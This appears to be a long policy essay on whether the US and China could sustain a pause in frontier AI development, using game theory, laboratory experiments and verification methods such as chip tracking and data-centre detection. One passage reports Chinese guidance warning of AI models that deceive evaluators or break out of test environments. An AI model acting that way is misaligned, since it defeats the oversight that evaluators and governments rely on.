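The author argues that a project can look exactly like safety research or narrow AI development until it crosses the decisive level. Inspectors could not tell the difference from records of computer use, whereas secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that accumulates. This is a serious problem for pacing, or for a pause that allows large safety experiments, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of permitted work. It is less of a problem for a ban on large training runs, since any such run would be a violation whatever its purpose. A commenter suggests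 limiting chip factories and giant data centres instead. The author agrees that this would be "definitely stronger" than monitoring software, but doubts that a ceiling on computing power would reliably hold down capability. Inspectors don't need certainty, though, because stopping half of all breakouts already makes restraint noticeably easier to sustain, as the table above shows.

The case against the rationality of restraint uses a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice paid and what the best choice would have paid, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The essay compares two regrets. A country that pauses might find that its rival has secretly won everything, while a country that defects might get caught and suffer sanctions or military strikes. The first loss is far larger, so the rule favours defecting. But that comparison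 omits the possibility that the defector loses control of what it builds. With invented payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from defecting | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is cheating and will win unless opposed | 0 | 100 | 100 for pausing |
| The rival complies and catches the defector | 10 | −20 | 30 for defecting |
| The rival complies and the defector loses control | 10 | −200 | 210 for defecting |

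The rule recommends defecting when only the first two rows are counted, and pausing when all three are. Replying to a comment about this danger, the author says that the prize then becomes a lottery and that the verification problem remains. But a rule based only on worst cases must also count the lottery's worst result. The essay's version of the calculation also wouldn't show that pausing is "dominated", as the essay claims, because a dominated option never does better than the alternative, and a country caught defecting would have done better to pause.

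Finally, the author argues that uncertainty favours racing, because a country would need to be almost sure that its rival was not cheating, could never be that sure, and would grow more suspicious with time. But how sure it needs to be depends on the payoffs, as in the assurance games of the first section. Suspicion has to keep growing only if the parties learn nothing from inspections that find no cheating, so this premise depends heavily on the one about verification.

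One of the author's concerns remains. Those most willing to defect from a pause are likely to be the most reckless, because a party that thinks superintelligence is easy to control has the least to fear from building it alone. The author tentatively suggests entangling the two countries' AI development so that neither could reach the decisive level by itself.

### How restraint can survive a known end

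For backward induction to work, each party must know which round is last, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that tiny gaps in what each player knows about the other's knowledge are enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, even if both players always know the number of rounds to within one and almost always know it exactly. A government that knew the official end date but wasn't sure whether its rival expected a short extension could be in this position. Even then, cooperation would not be the only equilibrium.

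Doubt about the rival's character has a stronger effect. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. This gives a calculating player a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If it defects against a cooperative opponent, it reveals that it is not restricted to tit-for-tat, and both defect for the rest of the game. So it protects its reputation until the end is near, and the opponent cooperates too because it benefits in the meantime.

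The number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Rescale the payoffs so that joint restraint is worth 1 and joint racing 0, and let *a* be the payoff from racing alone and *b* the payoff from holding back alone. Leaving aside equilibria that are worse for both players than another one, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*t*)/*t*

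rounds remain. In the opening example *a* is 2 and *b* is −0.5, so if *t* is 10%, the formula gives 63 rounds. A three-year pause in which the parties observed and answered each other monthly would have only 36 rounds, and the formula would guarantee nothing. If they did so weekly, it would guarantee restraint for the first 93 of 156 weeks. The true figure should be better, because the bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which it allows for ten rounds of defection when there should be only one.

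The kind of doubt also matters. A government may suspect that its rival prefers joint restraint, rather than suspecting that it plays tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues find that this suspicion can sustain cooperation only if both sides hold it, and that even then mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In their model, a player that loses its reputation always faces the consequences. A country that could win outright would not, so reputation would deter a breakout less than ordinary cheating.

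*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) gives the most useful reply for designing a pause. Backward induction rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end because the last round has only one equilibrium. If the last round instead has a better and a worse equilibrium for each player, the players can agree to reward earlier cooperation with the better one. Under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, they can then achieve almost any feasible average payoff that leaves each player better off than the worst punishment the others could impose.

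The last round of a pause is the restart. Suppose that after month twelve the countries can either restart carefully together, which is worth 20 to each, or scramble, which is worth 15, and that each wants to do whatever the other does. Racing in month twelve gains a country 2 but turns the careful restart into a scramble, which costs it 5. Both therefore hold back in month twelve and in every month before it. Even a certain breakout, which would be worth 20 and leave no restart to share, is worth less than one more month of restraint followed by the careful restart, which are worth 23 together. Benoît and Krishna (1998) generalise this by treating any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game" and asking whether the end-game contains enough of a threat, and an unavoidable race after the pause contains none.

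### What players do in experiments

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) tests how quickly cooperation unravels among real people. It reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner, and knew whether a game had four rounds or eight. Joint cooperation earned each player 51 points a round and joint defection 39. In the strong-temptation version, a lone defector got 87 points and the partner 5. In the weak-temptation version, the defector got 63 and the partner 22.

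The second column below is calculated with their formula. It gives how likely the partner must be to cooperate until someone defects, rather than always defect, for starting cooperatively to be worth the risk.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in round one, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round one, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
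| Strong temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Weak temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Weak temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Longer games increased cooperation because there was more to gain from it, apparently not because players found it harder to reason back through more rounds. The two middle versions differ in length but require the same confidence, and their first-round cooperation rates were statistically indistinguishable.

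Players did learn to defect earlier, but slowly. With experience, most came to cooperate up to some chosen round and defect from then on. In the eight-round game with weak temptation, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate longer play. After 1,000 simulated games, first-round cooperation was still above 80% in this version, while in the other three it soon fell below 10%.

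Unravelling may also stop. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. First defections came earlier for several days, but their timing settled after about a week, with roughly 40% of players refusing to defect earlier. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the reputation model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. In that paper's data, as tabulated by Embrey and colleagues, cooperation in the first of ten rounds rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while cooperation in the final round fell from 14% to zero.

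These results are decent evidence that a known end does not by itself destroy cooperation at the start, but they are poor evidence about breakouts, because the students saw every move immediately and nobody could win the whole game by cheating once. Governments would also play the game only once or twice, with advisers who can do backward induction on the first day. The final-round figures are the most worrying, because in all four versions almost nobody cooperated when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

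### Ways to end a pause

A fixed date is easy to verify and gives companies and investors something to plan around, but it also creates the known last month that backward induction depends on. The danger in that month is probably a head start rather than a breakout, which takes time. In Gan's simulation, a breakout that began in the last four months of the pause would come too late. Starting a training run three weeks early would be much easier. If everyone expects this, they will all want to start four weeks early, and so on.

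Ending the pause when AI meets agreed safety conditions removes the fixed end date, but it can create a period in which each party would rather build superintelligence alone than keep waiting. By the calculation given earlier, a party that thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good would want to build alone once the risk fell below 10%. If the agreement allows a restart only at 1%, each party would have this incentive while safety research brought the risk down from 10% to 1%. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* says more generally that a pause could be stable while the danger is high and need separate coordination towards its end. A stricter safety condition protects the world better if the parties keep to it, but it also lengthens the time during which they are tempted to break the agreement.

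In a staged restart, the parties raise the ceiling one step at a time and test the results before the next step. A party that moves early gains at most one step if the others catch it, and they can respond by withholding the next. The stages would also help contain the rush of progress that could come from computing power and algorithms stored up during a pause. The main drawback is slow testing, since ten steps with two months of tests after each would take 20 months. The last step would also still need something valuable to follow it, so that the parties have something left to withhold.

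Under renewal by review, the agreement lapses unless the parties extend it. How often they should review it depends on how likely they think renewal is. In the month before a review, a country compares a certain breakout, worth 20, with one more month of restraint plus what it can expect from renewal. If a lapsed agreement is worth nothing to either side, restraint requires the following:

| Time between reviews | Least chance of renewal at each review |
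|---|---|
| One month | 85% |
| Three months | 65% |
| One year | 32% |

Long intervals between reviews make an agreement less sensitive to doubts about its future, but also slower to adapt, for example when growing stocks of chips require faster inspections. The parties could get some stability and some flexibility by reviewing the technical limits often and the agreement itself rarely.

### Who decides when to restart?

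*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out the most detailed scheme for starting and ending a pause. It sets no dates in advance. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and makes it safer. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold.

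Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. They don't propose values for either, and expect whoever makes the decision to need some discretion. Who that would be differs across four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
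| Contract among developers | The developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Leaving the decision to restart to each developer is the weakest arrangement. Alaga and Schuett expect the developers whose own models did not fail to want to restart first, and once one restarts, the rest have little reason to wait. A collective vote might break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett consider a shared auditor the best compromise for the near term and would eventually prefer a legal requirement.

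No pause is known to be the last, because a new one can begin whenever another model fails. This helps protect the scheme against backward induction, an advantage its designers don't discuss. The same few companies would meet in each pause, so a company that restarted early would damage its reputation for the next one. The students at New York University changed partners after every game, so they had no such reason to cooperate.

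However, the trigger can be abused. A leading company could falsely report that its model had failed a test in order to delay competitors, and a company that is behind could do the same to gain time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and whistleblower protection as remedies. They also warn that developers who kept improving their algorithms on small models during a pause could make a sudden leap once it ended, so the rules have to slow research as well as deployment. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits.

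The scheme was designed for companies, but two governments have no regulator above them. They could appoint a joint technical panel, but would still have to settle what happens when its members disagree. If the pause continues until both governments consent to end it, a government that benefits from the freeze can prolong it by refusing, and the other may conclude that cheating is the only way out. If either government can end the pause by declaring the conditions met, its rival has to be ready for a restart at any time. A notice period would make the second rule less dangerous. A government that thought the conditions were met would announce its restart several months ahead, with inspectors still in place, and the other could use that time to dispute the evidence or prepare its own restart.

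## Can the parties predict whether the others will comply?

Rules for ending a pause help only if the parties expect one another to follow them. How confident they need to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that, in an assurance game, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. By the same calculation as in the first section, a party should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

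That threshold depends on two differences. Trusting a rival that complies gains a party 1, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Trusting a rival that races costs it 2, because it gets 0 instead of 2. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so the terms of an agreement can move it:

| Change to the game | Confidence needed to comply |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Monitoring cuts the payoff from racing alone from 3 to 2.5 | 57% |
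| Joint restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 | 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Racing alone is worth 2.5 and holding back alone is worth 1 | 40% |

A party that is 60% confident its rival will comply would race in the first row and comply in the second, even though its confidence hasn't changed. In this example, protecting the party that complies encourages compliance even more than punishing the one that cheats. A reserve of chips might protect a cheated party by letting it catch up, but its rival could easily mistake the reserve for preparation to cheat.

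### Doubt about the other side's doubt

A rival that wants the slowdown will still race if it doubts that others will comply. Suppose A and B both have the original payoffs, so each will comply only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B wants the slowdown, which would be enough if wanting it always led to compliance. But A also thinks there is a 20% chance that B, even if it wants the slowdown, doubts A too much to comply. A therefore puts the chance that B will comply at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and races. If B can follow this reasoning, B races too. Each gets 2 instead of 4, although both wanted the slowdown and each thought the other probably did. With the monitoring in the second row of the table, 64% would have been enough and both could have complied.

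Thomas Schelling described the same trap in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A homeowner takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays for RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government could attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a decisive weapon that the rival was nowhere near building.

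A joint announcement would reduce this doubt more than private reassurances to each side, because each also needs to know what the other has heard. If inspectors told Washington and Beijing separately that both were complying, Washington might still worry that Beijing hadn't received the message or didn't believe it.

### How much trust does stopping take?

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a version of its model in which each firm would prefer to stop if its rival did, but suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", though a government that valued winning above survival would behave the same way. Stopping is permanent, as in the rest of the paper, but here the rival learns of it only after a random delay.

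In their numerical example, firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and a year of racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster (if one unit of time is a year). When news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, the paper's formulas give these values, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

| The firm's plan | If the rival is willing to stop | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
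| Stop at an agreed moment, when a willing rival would also stop | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race past the agreed moment until news arrives that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stop first, and hope that the rival follows once it notices | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race forever, as the rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The first two rows show that a firm should stop at the agreed moment if it thinks there is at least an 8.7% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Below that level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The last two rows show that a firm would stop first, without any agreed moment, if its trust were above 17.4%. Between the two thresholds, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17.4%, two willing firms can still end up racing forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust grows, and is at most about 4% at 50% trust.

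These thresholds are far below two-thirds because racing is so dangerous in the example that a firm has little to lose by stopping. If the annual chance of disaster were 45% instead of 63%, the same formulas would give a threshold of about 38%. A rival's willingness to stop is therefore least reliable when the danger is moderate, which is also when a real government would be least sure that stopping is in its own interest.

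In one result, more transparency does not always help the firms coordinate. At 8.3% trust, they can stop together if news takes an average of four years or six months, but not if it takes two years or one. With quicker news, a firm loses less by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. Once news travels fast enough, the risk of stopping first is small enough for a firm to do so and let its rival see. The problem is probably milder for reversible pauses, because a firm able to restart would risk less by stopping first.

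### What can a prediction rest on?

A rival's statements about what it wants are the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the weakest. In the game that opened this section, a party that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint, which could persuade its rival to hold back, even if it plans to race only out of fear. Monitoring can make promises more informative. If quick discovery cut the payoff from racing alone below 2, a party that planned to race would no longer gain by persuading its rival to stop, so it would have no reason to lie.

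Knowing how much danger a rival perceives is more useful, because that perception affects which game the rival is playing. Outsiders can look for signs of fear that are harder to fake than speeches, such as money moved from capability work to safety research, or limits on the government's own use of its best models. But fear can also drive a government to race if it fears its rival's recklessness more than its own. A government's fear may also fade during a quiet pause, and its rival might not notice until compliance had begun to slip.

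Domestic law gives some protection against a government changing its mind, because a legislature usually has to repeal a statute in public, which gives other countries some warning. But this protection depends on enforcement, and the law may exempt secret government projects. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that many of China's binding rules apply because a company offers generative AI to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. The US government can therefore infer little from these rules about whether a Chinese company would stop developing a model that it used only internally. The Chinese government can infer no more from American law, since Amodei's checkpoints for dangerous capabilities are still a proposal.

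Past conduct is better evidence when a party has had real chances to cheat. Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or a careless cheat with a 10% chance of being caught each month. After seven months without detecting a violation, the government would put the probability that its rival is honest at just over two-thirds, and after a year at 78%. But a patient cheat that planned to comply until month 18 would have the same record after a year as an honest party, so the government couldn't use that record to distinguish between them. Years of compliance can therefore reduce the fear of careless or impulsive cheating while doing little to reduce the fear of a planned breakout.

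A rival's record is also most useful for predicting what it will do under similar conditions. A company that kept its promise to delay a product by a month hasn't shown that it would give up a decisive lead.

### Signals that cost something

Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest state, from indices, which observers trust because they seem tied to a state's real abilities or intentions. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies a similar idea to reassurance. Kydd defines trusting a state as believing that it would rather cooperate than exploit the other side's cooperation. A gesture builds this trust if a trustworthy state would make it but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by making it.

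An expensive gesture doesn't necessarily show that a country will comply. Suppose an honest country and a dishonest one would each get 4 from joint restraint and 2 from an open race, but the dishonest one would get 5 from racing alone. Persuading a suspicious rival to stop is then worth 2 to the honest country and 3 to the dishonest one, so the dishonest country would spend more on a gesture that made its rival trust it. For example, a country that planned to cheat might find it worthwhile to spend heavily on a safety institute.

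A better gesture makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose the country puts some of its best chips under foreign seal, which lowers its payoff by 1 whether it races or complies. Sealing the chips also cuts the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, before that 1 is subtracted. A dishonest country that sealed its chips and then raced alone would end up with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get from an open race. If it sealed the chips and complied, it would get 3. Its rival would no longer need to know whether it was honest, because even a dishonest country would do better by complying.

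That reassurance lasts only as long as the seal constrains the country. If the country bought or built replacements, the payoff from racing alone would rise again, and the original gesture would no longer reflect its incentives. Spending money once can show what a party wanted at the time, but to predict compliance two years later, its rivals need to see a sacrifice that still limits what it can do then. The parties might therefore have to repeat or enlarge such gestures as their stocks of computing power grow.

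The strength of a signal also depends on how often a party that planned to race would send it. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a competitor is sincere, then sees it postpone a training run, which the company believes 90% of sincere competitors would do. If it believes that only 30% of insincere ones would do the same, its confidence that the competitor is sincere rises to 75%, above the two-thirds threshold. If it believes that 60% would, its confidence rises only to 60%. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining by at least six weeks is a real sacrifice in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart. But competitors can't easily tell whether the company would have been ready in November anyway, or would have wanted the time for other reasons. A limit would be more persuasive if outsiders could check it and could see that the company was ready to start the run.

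### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

Knowing a rival's capabilities is different from knowing what it will do, and may even make restraint harder. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The model compares races where capabilities are unknown, where each state knows only its own, and where all capabilities are public.

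Making capabilities public can ease or intensify a race, depending on how close the states are. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change who wins. If they discover they are close, they may cut safety sharply, because a small gain could now decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves.

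A race to superintelligence might well be highly decisive, and most estimates put the United States and China only months apart. If both are true, proof of the narrow gap could increase the pressure to cut corners. But the model covers how carefully states race and doesn't cover whether they would keep an agreement to slow down. Knowing that the gap was small might do less harm under an agreement that limited both sides, since neither could act on that knowledge without first breaking the limits.

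Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about a related question in the essays for RAND. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because each side would know better what to expect. Brundage answers that the speed is itself the danger, because fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on racing states being willing to show each other their capabilities. But a state that expects to gain from surprise has a strong reason to hide its progress, and a faster race leaves less time to persuade it to disclose.

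### How good are people's predictions?

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked them how likely the other player was to cooperate. In one version, each game lasted exactly eight rounds. In the other, each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted eight rounds on average but nobody knew which round would be the last. The payoffs came from earlier experiments in which people had cooperated at similarly high rates at the start of both kinds of game.

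The players' predictions were fairly accurate, and they looked ahead. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, participants in the fixed-length game put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight below 60%. In the game with a random end, players with the same history put it above 95%. Players thus made very different predictions from the same record, depending on what they thought their partners still had to gain.

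Players who cooperated in the first round and found that their partner had defected lowered their estimate of future cooperation by more than 40 percentage points on average. In a slowdown, one early violation could damage trust to a similar degree, especially if the other parties couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

Near the end of the fixed-length game, players still expected slightly too much cooperation. This helped sustain cooperation, because a player who expects a partner to cooperate for one more round has less reason to defect now. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 80% of participants cooperated more than was optimal given how others actually behaved, although most acted sensibly given their beliefs. In the game with a random end, players expected too little cooperation in the early rounds. Two governments starting a pause with no fixed end date might make the same mistake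 and refuse an agreement that both would have kept.

The participants' expectations still differed after they gained experience. In more than three-quarters of cases, a player's first-round prediction differed by over 10 percentage points from the rate of cooperation the player had seen in earlier games. Aoyagi and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to a lack of evidence about other players' strategies. Two players may follow different strategies, one forgiving a defection and the other punishing it forever, yet behave identically as long as everyone cooperates. Likewise, the longer everyone complied with a pause, the less the parties would learn about how the others would react to a violation.

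Other experiments with random endings have found that people often fail to settle on cooperation even when it is an equilibrium. A long future makes cooperation possible, but players still have to believe their partner will try it.

Participants in these experiments, like those in the experiments with a known end, could see every move and played many games. Governments would have neither advantage, but they would know far more about each other than anonymous participants do. However, much of that knowledge comes from a history of rivalry.

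### How Washington, Beijing and the companies read one another

In late 2026, each government could read the other's public statements as evidence of an intent to race. Mint's *America versus China* reports that Trump called the proposal to slow down a "sick conspiracy" against AI and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Brussels Times reports that, at the time of Xi's September visit, Trump posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". Taken literally, these statements mean that Trump placed a high value on winning and very little on a slowdown. Xi spoke of shared responsibility and of keeping AI under human control, but did not agree to slow down.

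Beijing's response to Amodei's first essay is more ambiguous than it looks. On 14 September, Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown and about his claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao sees this as a response to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular way of pacing. The state-run Global Times was blunter and called the essay a Cold War playbook.

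Beijing has reasons to be suspicious, since Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead. According to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Chinese leaders interpret talk of new safety rules as an attempt to slow China down until the United States has a "monopoly". Beijing would also expect chip controls from an American government that meant to race, so the controls can't reassure it that Washington would stop. A limit on the largest American training runs would be better evidence, because a racing government would be much less willing to accept one.

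American politicians express a similar suspicion. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China. Representative Kat Cammack wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Someone who believes this will treat Chinese support for a slowdown as a trick and Chinese opposition as proof that China will race. No statement from Beijing could then raise American confidence, but a visible limit on Chinese development still might if it set China back.

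The two governments seem to have different fears about AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Week, says Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat and worry more that it could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. American companies already use AI to build better AI, whereas Chinese companies are short of computing power and think losing control of this process is a long way off. If Chan is right, American chip controls may be delaying the point at which Beijing fears AI enough to want a slowdown for its own sake.

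Yet Chinese officials have begun to describe some of the dangers that worry American companies. A national technical committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. In September, China's cyberspace regulator also urged vigilance over frontier models that bypass the environments meant to contain them. The framework is only guidance, as Zhao notes, so it is much better evidence that Chinese experts recognise these dangers than that Chinese companies would stop because of them. On the American side, Bessent has said the two countries need to discuss the threat of uncontrollable agents.

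Companies' behavior is no easier to predict. At Davos in January, Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down, which implies that he didn't expect goodwill alone to be enough. The endorsements from Altman, Hassabis and Musk in September required little of them. Analysts at the data company PitchBook, quoted by Mint, describe the safety appeals from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "tactical market strategies". Google released four frontier models in the autumn, which could mean that it rejects a slowdown or that it would accept one and is waiting for its rivals to move first.

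Each government also has to predict what the other side's companies will do. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, notes that rival companies keep each other from slowing down, and so do rival countries. Beijing may therefore doubt an American promise even if it believes the president, because it isn't sure he could hold competing companies to the deal. Washington has similar doubts about what Chinese companies would do with smuggled or rented chips.

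Reddy expects the two governments to start with something narrower, such as notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Each would learn something about the other's honesty at little risk. They would learn less about whether the other would comply with a slowdown, because even a government that planned to race would want to know whether a cyberattack came from a runaway agent or from its rival's army.

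## What can monitoring reveal, and how soon must it do so?

News that a rival has broken the limits is useful only if it arrives in time. In an extension of their September model, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how late it can arrive. Each firm's new capability stays internal for a fixed lag, *L*, and the rival sees it only when the firm deploys it. A firm that races while its rival paces gains 1 − *g* units of capability on the rival per unit of time, so it is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms now move at top speed.

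Take the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3) and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. As before, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm, and racing is worth between 0.345, if the rival responds at once, and about 0.417, if it never does. With a lag of *L*, racing is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*)

This reaches 0.4 when the lag *L* is about 0.61. The firms can keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than that, since otherwise each would rather defect. At 0.61, a defector would lead by about 0.30 units of capability, which would make its profits about 36% higher than in a level race.

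The same calculation for other hazards, using the formula in the paper's Proposition 4, gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Defector's lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 or above | Pacing can last at any lag | – |

Monitoring matters only when firms put the hazard of racing between 0.5 and 1, the same cutoffs as in the model without a lag. Below 0.5, catching a defector quickly doesn't help, and above 1 it isn't needed. Between the cutoffs, monitoring can be much slower if firms think racing is more dangerous: firms that put the hazard at 0.9 can tolerate a lag about seven times as long as firms that put it at 0.6. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

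In the earlier illustration, joint racing adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth and slowing down alone subtracts 20. If safety also advances at half of top speed and firms discount future profits at 20% a year, the same formula implies that firms that estimate the hazard at 6% a year could keep pacing with a lag of up to about five months. Firms that estimate it at 10% a year could do so with a lag of up to 2.4 years.

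These limits are probably too generous. In this version of the game, a hidden model neither earns money nor creates danger until its owner deploys it. A real company could use a hidden model to speed up its research, and its lead would then grow faster than the formula assumes. The game also assumes that a defector gains only higher profits, but a government that feared a breakout would care more about the response window, which in Gan's main example falls from 12 months to under six during the first two years of a pause. Monitoring public releases would not be nearly enough, because companies can use their best models internally for a long time before releasing them.

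### What there is to see

Monitors could look for a violation in several places. The detection times below are rough inferences from how each method works, not measurements.

| What to watch | Main methods | When a violation might come to light | Main cost | Readiness | What stays hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Factory and sales records, a register of chip locations | Weeks or months, at the next stocktake | Some commercial secrecy | Could begin soon for new chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
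| Data centres and power | Satellites, electricity records, site visits | Months, often during construction | Small when done from outside | Already in use | Small sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors, power and network measurements, repeats of declared runs | Hours or days at a monitored site | Equipment at every site | Partly ready | Runs at unknown sites |
| Research | Resident auditors, code review, interviews, whistleblowers | Days with full access, otherwise perhaps years | Secrecy and staff privacy | People could start now, automated tools later | Ideas that need few chips |
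| Internal models | Evaluators who test models before release | Days or weeks | Access to a company's most valuable models | Starting at some companies | Models the evaluators don't know about |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

AI chips are the easiest thing to limit, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI hardware. They think inspectors could keep control of chips in monitored data centres, if necessary by cutting the power. They also think the parties could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if tracking failed. They expect efforts to find chips already in unknown hands to fail first.

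Open research gives some idea of how hard it would be to locate existing AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large, visible sites, so a serious search would find more. Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and estimates that the parties could trace 98.5% of chips, but that would still leave about 300,000 of today's stock untraced.

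Satellites are good at finding large data centres, which need distinctive cooling equipment. One open-source detection program found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four of these. The figures also assume that nobody was trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well do better than open-source researchers.

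Electricity records can identify sites with large, steady loads for inspectors to visit, but such a load doesn't prove that anyone is training AI there. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines.

How soon monitors must find a hidden site depends on the compute cap. A site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about three days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty and about eight years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Under the strict cap, monitors have to find the site before the run starts, because they are unlikely to catch it in progress. The looser cap gives them years to find the site but allows much more capable AI in the meantime.

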